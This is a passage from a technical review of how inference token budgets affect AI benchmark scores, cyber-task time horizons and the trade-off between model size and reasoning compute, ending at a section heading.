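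The main experiment covered three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects. HealthBench grades answers in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote.

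AISI added earlier results for ten models on a set of 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) cybersecurity exercises, in which the agent breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. It also added earlier results for five models on The Last Ones, a cybersecurity benchmark that consists of a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

All models worked in the same simple scaffold, which let them spend large budgets in three ways:

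- The limit per attempt was 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the CTFs and 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals include input, output and reasoning.
- When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If three or more submissions in a row said the same thing, a second model ended the attempt.

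The researchers ran each model on each task ten times, five times under each of two feedback conditions. In the "no feedback" condition, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. In the "oracle" condition, it received a result showing whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the attempt ended after a fully correct answer.

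The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically use and AISI's limit. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain starts from its upper end. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
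|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that going beyond typical budgets improves scores little on the two software benchmarks. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the typical maximum budget is already close to AISI's limit. Its scores rise more per tenfold increase in budget than those on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. By contrast, the curves for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are close to flat. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only twelve problems, so it amounts to between one and two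 extra problems solved.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports larger gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The software gains are larger because the post starts from a smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues start at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, so their baseline already includes most of what the post counts as a gain.

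The starting point can't explain the other figure, because the paper also starts FrontierMath at 1 million tokens and starts Humanity's Last Exam far lower. The post probably gives relative increases there. FrontierMath's average score rose 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%.

### One model has many curves

The shape of a score curve depends on how the evaluator lets the model spend its budget and counts success. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, even in the condition without feedback, but a real user would have to know which submission to believe. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected because models kept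 their correct answers.

Oracle feedback, which tells the model whether each answer is right, helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submission there added 25 points to the first-try score with feedback and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where tests can check the code, but a person with an unsolved question has no answer key. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

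The score at a given budget also depends on whether the tokens go to one attempt or several. When the researchers divided the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by 6 points on TerminalBench and by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an attempt needs many tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Achieving these scores in practice would require someone to recognise the correct attempt.

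A flat curve can also come from the set-up. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer, long before it ran out of tokens. No HealthBench attempt in that condition reached the 10-million-token limit. A scaffold that pushed the model to check its work might produce gains that this one did not, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

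### What newer models gained

Newer models generally had higher curves. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two attempts), efficiency (the output tokens it needed for those tasks) and reliability (how often its attempts at them succeeded). They then estimated how each changed with a model's release date. The estimates below are expressed as the difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

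| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

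The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability, which describes the results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam well. On the CTFs, the token savings were also large, and they remained at about 60% on the 27 exercises that every model solved. But reach grew on all six benchmarks, and a task that no older model can solve at any tested budget has no earlier cost to compare with. Spending at a fixed score doesn't capture this progress, which is why METR doubts in its note that this measure is sufficient for new models.

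Newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the CTFs, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, so a model with a higher average curve isn't necessarily better at every task.

### Time horizons and the token budget

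AISI estimates time horizons for its CTF tasks at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. It reports that the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had previously estimated a doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean a doubling about every three months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

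The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from earlier in 2026, reports that the longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. It also reports that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that a horizon is impossible to calculate. An increase is credible, since models solved more long tasks with more tokens, but the true horizon at 50 million tokens could be well above or below 14 hours.

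AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. To test this, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 CTFs. This minimum grew as a power of the time the task takes a skilled human, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, fits the pattern, as no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

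The post also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This is hard to reconcile with the fit. With an exponent of 1, going from a minute to an hour would raise the token count 60-fold, but the rule of thumb implies about a thousandfold increase. The two agree only if the rule's orders of magnitude are very loose. The fit also covers only tasks that some agent solved, and AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis.

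Tokens also cannot be the only limit on the horizon. If they were, an exponent of 1 or less would mean that 20 times the budget allows tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so many long tasks were probably still too hard for the models. This comparison is rough because there were no tasks longer than 12 hours.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found only a weak link between the time a developer would need for a task and the tokens an AI agent uses on it. They ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems that experts had rated by developer time. The rank correlation between these ratings and token use was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

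The two results are compatible. AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the least compute, over a wide range of task lengths, whereas Bai and colleagues averaged all attempts, including failures, and grouped tasks into only three broad categories. The time a task takes a human is a rough guide to the budget an evaluation needs, but it can't predict how much compute a particular task will use.

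### Tasks where more compute doesn't help

Score curves are most useful when scores rise over a wide range of budgets, which many curves don't show. All six models reached their plateau on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. For a benchmark like this, one score at a stated budget gives nearly as much information as the full curve.

Some models reach a limit that more compute doesn't raise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on tasks including mathematics, science questions, calendar planning, mazes and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. As the travelling salesman problems grew, the models' token use stopped rising at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy kept falling.

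The researchers then gave GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, up to 256 attempts per problem and assumed a perfect checker that always picked the best one. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on easy problems but barely improved on hard ones, even with the perfect checker. A budget 256 times larger can barely help if the task is far enough beyond the model.

Like Kaiser and colleagues, Balachandran and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can use very different numbers of tokens. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An unusually long answer from a given model was sometimes a sign that it was having trouble with the problem. These models are nearly two years old, and newer ones use long budgets better, so the limits have probably changed.

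Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in agents. When they ranked a model's four attempts at a problem by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also spent more on problems none of them solved than on problems all of them solved, apparently because they couldn't detect when to stop.

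This doesn't show that raising a token limit lowers the score. An attempt can use many tokens because the agent is stuck, in which case the failure causes the high token use. A score curve like AISI's, which counts a task as solved from the first correct submission, can never fall, so it would miss any harm from longer work, such as models replacing good HealthBench answers. To detect harm, an evaluator has to plot the score of the model's final answer.

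### What a curve costs

For agents, one long attempt at a task is usually enough to measure results at many budgets. The evaluator records the token count at which the model first solves the task, which shows whether it would have succeeded under any smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. METR's note adds that the agent must not plan around its limit. A model that knows its budget might work differently under different limits, as a person would with a day rather than a week, and each budget would then need its own attempts.

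Each effort setting needs a separate run. Running GPT-6 Astra at all five levels on the Artificial Analysis index used about 141 million output tokens, 2.6 times as many as max effort alone. Most developers and testers can afford that.

The expensive part of reporting scores at many budgets is testing at large enough ones. In early 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10, five attempts at each of the 71 CTFs would cost about $3,550 per model. But the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues involved 23,880 attempts, and a university group may not be able to afford an experiment of that size.

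A tester can look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at very large ones because most of the extra money goes to attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the lowest cost between these extremes. That budget suits someone who wants tasks done cheaply, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to test larger ones.

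Extrapolating from cheaper tests would save money, and AISI is working on ways to do it. In its tests, success rates on cyber tasks rise by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so they form a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, found the same pattern with no plateau. But a line fitted to small budgets can't show where a plateau will start. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of their five models both levelled off within 100 million tokens, the oldest after little progress and the newest near the end of the attack.

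### Safety tests at a single budget

The choice of budget matters most when a test is meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it in a different risk category. A score from the smaller budget alone would reflect the token limit as much as the model's ability.

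An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 40% of the time when each has a 5% chance, and about 97% of the time when each has a 30% chance. Reporting only the average success rate per attempt understates the danger.

Costs will also fall. An attempt that costs $60 today would cost $15 to $20 in a year if prices for a given quality keep falling three- to fourfold annually, as FutureTech's regression suggests. A company that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them, so its safety tests should cover budgets that will become cheap during the model's lifetime, not only those cheap at launch.

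A low fixed budget is still useful. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress because the tasks would otherwise be too easy to separate the best models, and because the limit allows comparisons with older results. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Results at small budgets also show what attackers with little money could achieve. But it would be a mistake to use a score meant for comparing models as evidence of a model's limits.

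Larsen's proposal to trigger safety tests by a rise in benchmark scores, instead of by effective FLOPs, also needs to specify an inference budget. Changing the effort setting alone can move GPT-6 Astra's index score by more than five points, so a rule that requires new tests after every five-point gain would otherwise be easy to trigger or avoid. The budget should be one at which the score has levelled off or, if it hasn't, the largest that a well-funded user could plausibly pay for.

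## How far longer reasoning can replace a larger model

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let an existing one do more computation on each question. Both use FLOPs, so researchers have tried to measure how many times more inference compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Some smaller models can't match the larger one with any amount of inference compute, because their scores stop improving well below it.

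Most careful measurements of how much inference compute it takes to replace a larger model date from 2021 to 2024. The models had no reasoning training, so researchers spent the extra compute on search or repeated attempts, whereas a current model would write one long chain of thought. The measured rates are probably out of date, but the reasons the substitution worked on some tasks and failed on others still apply.

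### Search in a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by the AlphaZero method, playing against themselves and searching ahead before every move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, and each position in it, called a node, takes one more forward pass. The number of nodes can be changed after training, so the same network can use more or less compute per move.

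A player trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single node.

This surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. Jones explains that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. Similarly, a language model's long chain of thought helps with one question, and the model starts again on the next. Jones also warns that the smooth relation between compute and playing strength may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

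### Five techniques and their limits

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI repeated and extended Jones's tests, and found that the amount of search that extra training can replace depends on how good the player is. Among weak players, ten times the training compute was equivalent to slightly more than 40 times the search. Among strong players, 40 times the training compute was equivalent to only about 13 times the search. At perfect play there was no tradeoff, because one combination used the least compute for both training and search.

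They then tried to draw curves of equal performance for each of four other techniques, with training compute on one axis and compute per query on the other. The table gives the largest factor by which each technique could shift these two amounts of compute, converted from the orders of magnitude they gave.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 | 5 | Saves inference compute only |
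| Pruning (deleting unimportant weights and retraining) | about 10 | about 10 | Saves inference compute only |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 | 40 | Trade disappears near perfect play |
| Repeated attempts, only a few of which count | 10 | 28 | Accuracy levels off |
| Repeated attempts, all of them checked | 1,000–10,000 | 100,000–1,000,000 | Unclear, since the figures rest on extrapolation |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | Too little data in 2023 |

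The limits come from the way each technique works. In the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of

L = E + AN^−a + BD^−b

where E, A, B, a and b are constants. A smaller model has a larger second term, and more data can compensate by shrinking the third. But the third term can't fall below zero. Once E + AN^−a alone exceeds the target loss, no amount of data will help, and the developer needs a larger model. Search and repeated attempts have a limit at each end. A system can't make fewer than one attempt, and beyond some number of attempts its accuracy stops rising. Curves of equal performance are therefore roughly L-shaped. Near the corner a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other, and along the arms extra compute of one kind buys almost nothing.

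As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than that. They thought combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000, but rarely more, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. Pruning and training on more data, for example, both shrink the model. GATE's exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from this analysis.

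A hundredfold increase in training compute is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they also concluded that a company might get next-generation performance on some tasks by running its current model for longer, at a cost too high for ordinary customers. Users can now buy a version of this through effort settings.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

The huge factors for checked attempts follow from simple probability. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

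1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 63% of the time. This chance varies widely across the problems in a benchmark. With more attempts, the model first solves the moderately hard problems and then the harder ones, so the number solved at least once can keep rising for a long time.

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests that identify correct attempts, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. On tasks without an automatic check, where majority voting or a scoring model chose the answer,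 results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the same split in results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. Its score rose with every increase in attempts when any correct attempt counted, but levelled off when it had to pick ten programs to submit. They had low confidence in the largest factors in the table because they had extrapolated over twice the range of the data. In results from Minerva, Google's mathematics model, accuracy levelled off even when any correct attempt counted.

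Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved where voting ends up. As the number of attempts grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct, and it can't go higher. The chance that the vote hasn't settled after n attempts is at most

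A × e^(−nδ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most frequent ones. Halving δ means that the vote needs four times as many attempts, so questions on which the model is torn between two answers are expensive.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over a thousand attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. With a reliable checker, ten attempts will produce the right answer 97% of the time. Weighting the votes with a scoring model falls between these two methods. If the scoring model gives correct answers twice the weight of wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote 60 to 40. The scoring model only has to score correct answers higher on average, but by enough to outweigh the original model's bias toward the wrong answer.

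### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues ran the best-known test of the trade-off between model size and inference compute in language models, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

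The researchers spent the extra compute on revision and on search. For revision, they trained the model to read up to four of its earlier attempts and write a better one. The revising model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers chose the final answer from the whole series of attempts, by vote or with a scoring model. For search, a scoring model rated each step of a solution. In beam search, for example, the model writes several versions of the next step and continues from those with the highest scores.

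The researchers had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times, then divided the problems into five groups by its success rate. These groups, which reflect how hard the problems were for this particular model, predicted the benefit of extra compute better than the benchmark's own difficulty labels.

In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew because it began to find solutions that scored well but were wrong, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut to only one or two steps. In the next two groups, beam search did better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress at any budget. Choosing the best method for each group could equal or nearly equal best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

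One experiment compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The small model often did better on easy and medium problems, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest ones. On problems between these levels, the result depended on how much extra compute the small model was allowed, which depends on how the comparison accounts for training compute.

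### A fair budget for the smaller model

A larger model takes more compute to train as well as to run. A fair comparison over a model's whole life should therefore give the smaller model the FLOPs saved in training as additional inference compute.

Snell and colleagues assume that both models train on the same text. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters, and inference takes 2N. If D_pre is the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of tokens the model generates over its life when it answers each question once, the small model costs

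X = 6N × D_pre for training

Y = 2N × D_inf for inference

A model M times larger costs M(X + Y). The small model can use the same total if it multiplies its inference compute by a factor k such that

X + kY = M(X + Y)

Solving for k gives M + (M − 1) × X/Y. The ratio X/Y is 3 × D_pre/D_inf, so with R standing for D_inf/D_pre, the inference tokens per pretraining token,

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

For M = 14 this is 14 + 39/R. The formula omits the compute used to score attempts, and the last column of the table below corrects for this. Snell and colleagues' scoring model is built on the same PaLM 2 model and has to read the attempts it judges. Reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one, so a scored attempt takes about twice as much compute, and the small model can make only about half as many attempts with the same total.

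| Inference tokens per pretraining token (R) | Extra compute for the small model (k) | Attempts it can afford if each one is scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 | 202 |
| 1 | 53 | 27 |
| 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Training ignored | 14 | 7 |

Which model is more efficient can depend on R. Suppose the small model needs 60 times its normal compute to match the large one on some set of problems. At R = 0.1 it is allowed 404 times its normal compute, which is more than enough. At R = 1 it is allowed 53 times and falls slightly short, and at R = 10 it falls far short. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the break-even point is an R of about 0.85. Snell and colleagues tested R values of 0.16, 0.79 and 22, which allow the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its normal compute. On the harder problems, the larger model did better at R = 22.

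For a popular product, R is large. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined 300 million users who each send one query a day for a year and receive 1,000 tokens each time. Those users would receive about 110 trillion tokens in total, while a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule. R is then about 31, and k for a model 14 times smaller is 15. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, as it may with a reasoning model, R would be about 310 and k would be 14.1, so training compute would barely affect k.

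The same holds for anyone who uses a model that someone else has already trained. They can't recover its training cost by choosing a smaller one, so for them k equals M. R is small in unusual cases, such as when a laboratory runs a new model on a limited set of problems to produce training data for the next one.

Three features of the experiment favour the small model. The large model was trained on no more text than the small one, although a developer following the Chinchilla rule with that much compute would have used more. It also made only one attempt per question, though it too could have made several. And the researchers left the 2,048 attempts used to establish how hard each problem was out of the small model's compute. On the other hand, their methods were simple by current standards, and models trained with reinforcement learning now use long chains of thought much better than models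 given the revision training of 2024 did.

### Dividing a budget between size and tokens

Wu and colleagues dealt with one of these problems by letting models of every size make many attempts. They took the Pythia models, an open-weight family, in five sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. At small budgets, many attempts by a small model gave the lowest error. As the budget grew, the small models levelled off one after another and larger ones took over. The best size N for a budget of C FLOPs per question followed

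log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

Applying the formula to budgets of 2⁴¹, 2⁴⁴ and 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, which Wu and colleagues also plotted, is a way to check its units. It gives best sizes of about 0.46 billion, 2.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The first two are within the range of model sizes they tested and the last is slightly above it, so the formula shouldn't be used for much larger budgets.

According to the formula, multiplying the budget by ten multiplies the best model size by 10^(1/1.19), or about 6.9. The number of tokens then grows by a factor of only 10/6.9, or about 1.4, under the 2N rule. Someone with ten times as much compute per question should therefore use nearly all of it for a larger model and very little for more attempts. This calculation leaves out training compute, which is appropriate for a user choosing among existing models.

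The same study is often cited for the opposite conclusion, that small models making many attempts are more efficient. Its main example is Llemma, a family of models for mathematics. Wu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model needed about half the FLOPs of the 34-billion-parameter model for comparable accuracy, and that on MATH it stayed ahead of the larger model until it had made about 128 attempts.

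But their FLOPs don't seem to include the scoring model. They list the same figure for majority voting, which doesn't use a scoring model, as for weighted voting, which does. The scoring model has 34 billion parameters, so it uses nearly five times as many FLOPs to read an answer as the 7-billion-parameter model uses to write it. The table compares the two Llemma models at similar budgets and adds an estimate of the scoring model's FLOPs.

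| | Llemma 7B, 32 attempts | Llemma 34B, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs to write the answers, per MATH question | 125 trillion | 152 trillion |
| MATH, majority vote | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| MATH, weighted vote | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| FLOPs including scoring, per MATH question | about 730 trillion | about 300 trillion |
| GSM8K, majority vote | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K, weighted vote | 85.4% | 86.0% |

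Majority voting gives the clearest comparison because it needs no scoring. With it, the smaller model is ahead by about one point on MATH, or five or six questions out of 500, and behind by more than four points on GSM8K. With weighted voting it is further ahead on MATH, but it uses more than twice as much compute once scoring is included. These results therefore show no general advantage for the smaller model at equal compute. The Pythia formula also leaves out the compute used for scoring. The same scoring model judged all the answers, so scoring an answer takes the same compute whichever model wrote it, and including that compute would make the best model size even larger.

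Better search saved compute. Wu and colleagues' method, REBASE, scores each step of a solution and generates more continuations from the promising ones. With 32 attempts, it brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 46.8% on MATH. Ordinary sampling reached 45.5% with 256 attempts and nearly seven times as many FLOPs, again not counting the scoring. The gain was concentrated on the harder problems. REBASE also improved the 34-billion-parameter model, from 46.7% with 64 ordinary attempts to 49.2% with 32, so the larger model was still more accurate.

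### Models trained to reason

Evidence on reasoning models is less controlled. Nobody has published a family of reasoning models in many sizes with complete costs, so researchers mostly have to compare models that differ in much more than size.

The 14-fold gap in tokens on GPQA Diamond comes from a comparison of this kind by Ruiloba Portilla, who grouped public results from Artificial Analysis by training compute and token use and averaged the best scores in each group. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, the token gap between neighbouring bands of training compute was about tenfold. Both figures are near the lower end of the range Villalobos and Atkinson predicted for language tasks in 2023, which was 10 to 100 times the inference compute to cut training compute tenfold.

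The agreement is encouraging, but the method can't separate the effect of training compute from the effects of other differences that come with it. Models with more training compute tend to be newer, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models score higher at any given number of tokens, so part of the factor of 14 may be due to better training methods. Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models, and some cells contain few models. The data cover only single runs, so they don't show how much repeated attempts with a checker would add.

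In every half-year period in the data, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. That number has generally risen, so newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. The score gained from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no clear trend. The data are too sparse to show whether the rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute is changing.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a closer pair, since OpenAI released them on the same day and training the larger took about nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, its score also rose more steeply as the budget grew, which was typical of the harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but the reverse seems more likely, because a smaller model that gains less from each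 extra token falls further behind as both reason longer.

This pair also shows how mixture-of-experts designs change the fair budget. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, but only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of these are active. By the 2N rule, the larger model uses only about 1.4 times as many FLOPs per token. If training is ignored, the smaller model can therefore write only 1.4 times as many tokens per question for the same compute, although it has less than a fifth of the weights. A factor like Snell and colleagues' 14 applies only to dense models, or to mixture-of-experts models whose active parameters differ by as much as their totals. When a large model uses few FLOPs per token, it is hard for a small model to make up the difference with longer reasoning.

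*Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the 2024 experiment, describes two further limits. Longer reasoning delays the answer, while a larger model could give a short answer sooner. It can also repeat the kind of work that training does once. A model treats each prompt separately, so if twenty users ask related questions about the same document, it may work out the same intermediate results twenty times.

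Snell's remedy is "sleep-time compute", in which a model reads the background material before anyone asks a question and writes down inferences that are likely to be useful. On mathematics problems split into background and question, models then reached similar accuracy with much less compute when answering. In total cost, the method did poorly when each background text had few questions and better as the number grew. On a software task, it helped at small budgets but did worse than ordinary longer reasoning at large ones. The method is a compromise between training and inference, since the preparation takes far less compute than a training run but helps only with questions on the same material.

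### When the model lacks the knowledge

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for language tasks excludes those that need specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Li's results on obscure questions support this exclusion. The hardest MATH problems in Snell and colleagues' test may be a related case, although the model could be missing a solution method there rather than a fact.

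Snell also reports a 2023 experiment on another substitute for size, in which researchers trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But accuracy on a test of factual questions fell as the researchers added more imitation data, and on most benchmarks the gap to ChatGPT barely narrowed. Starting from a larger base model did raise the scores. The small models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, except on narrow tasks that the training data covered well.

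Longer reasoning is a good substitute for a larger model when the smaller model already solves the problem some of the time and something reliable, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can recognise the right answer. For such tasks, a large increase in inference compute may replace a training run many times larger. Without a checker, longer reasoning is a much more limited substitute. By the best available estimates, reducing training compute tenfold then requires 10 to 100 times the inference compute, and this works only until the smaller model's performance levels off.

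If the smaller model's probability p of solving a problem in one attempt is zero, more attempts won't help. In practice, a p of zero can't be distinguished from a p of one in a million without running a very large number of attempts.

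## Which models look efficient when inference compute is held equal

Snell, Wu and their colleagues tested models without reasoning training, but a developer who wants a cheap model today is more likely to train a small one to write a long chain of thought. To judge whether this is more efficient than using a larger model that answers briefly, researchers have to compare the two at the same number of FLOPs per query. A controlled experiment that did this mostly favours the larger models with short answers, while a comparison of released models found that small models that reason at length do surprisingly well.

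### Short and long answers from the same teacher

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, distilled small "student" models from one large teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They collected two answers to each prompt, one with reasoning off and one with it on. They then trained one copy of each student on the short, direct answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, and another on the long answers to produce a reasoning model. Because the teacher and the prompts were the same, any difference between the copies comes from the format of the answers.

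The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most results come from training on 1.3 million general-purpose pairs, and others from training on 300,000 mathematics pairs. The evaluation used 18 benchmarks, half multiple-choice and half requiring the model to produce its own answer. Three language models graded only the final answers, by majority vote.

The table gives average scores, in percent, for students trained on the general-purpose pairs.

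| Student size | Open-ended math, instruction-tuned | Open-ended math, reasoning | General multiple-choice, instruction-tuned | General multiple-choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Reasoning students usually scored higher than instruction-tuned students of the same size, doing so in 28 of 40 comparisons across sizes, kinds of task and training sets. On open-ended math, the 3B reasoning student scored 55.4%, above the 14B instruction-tuned student's 53.6%. Ten of the twelve comparisons in which reasoning students did worse involved students trained only on mathematics. Among these, reasoning training cut the smallest student's score on general open-ended tasks from 31.8% to 8.2%.

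### The same students at equal FLOPs

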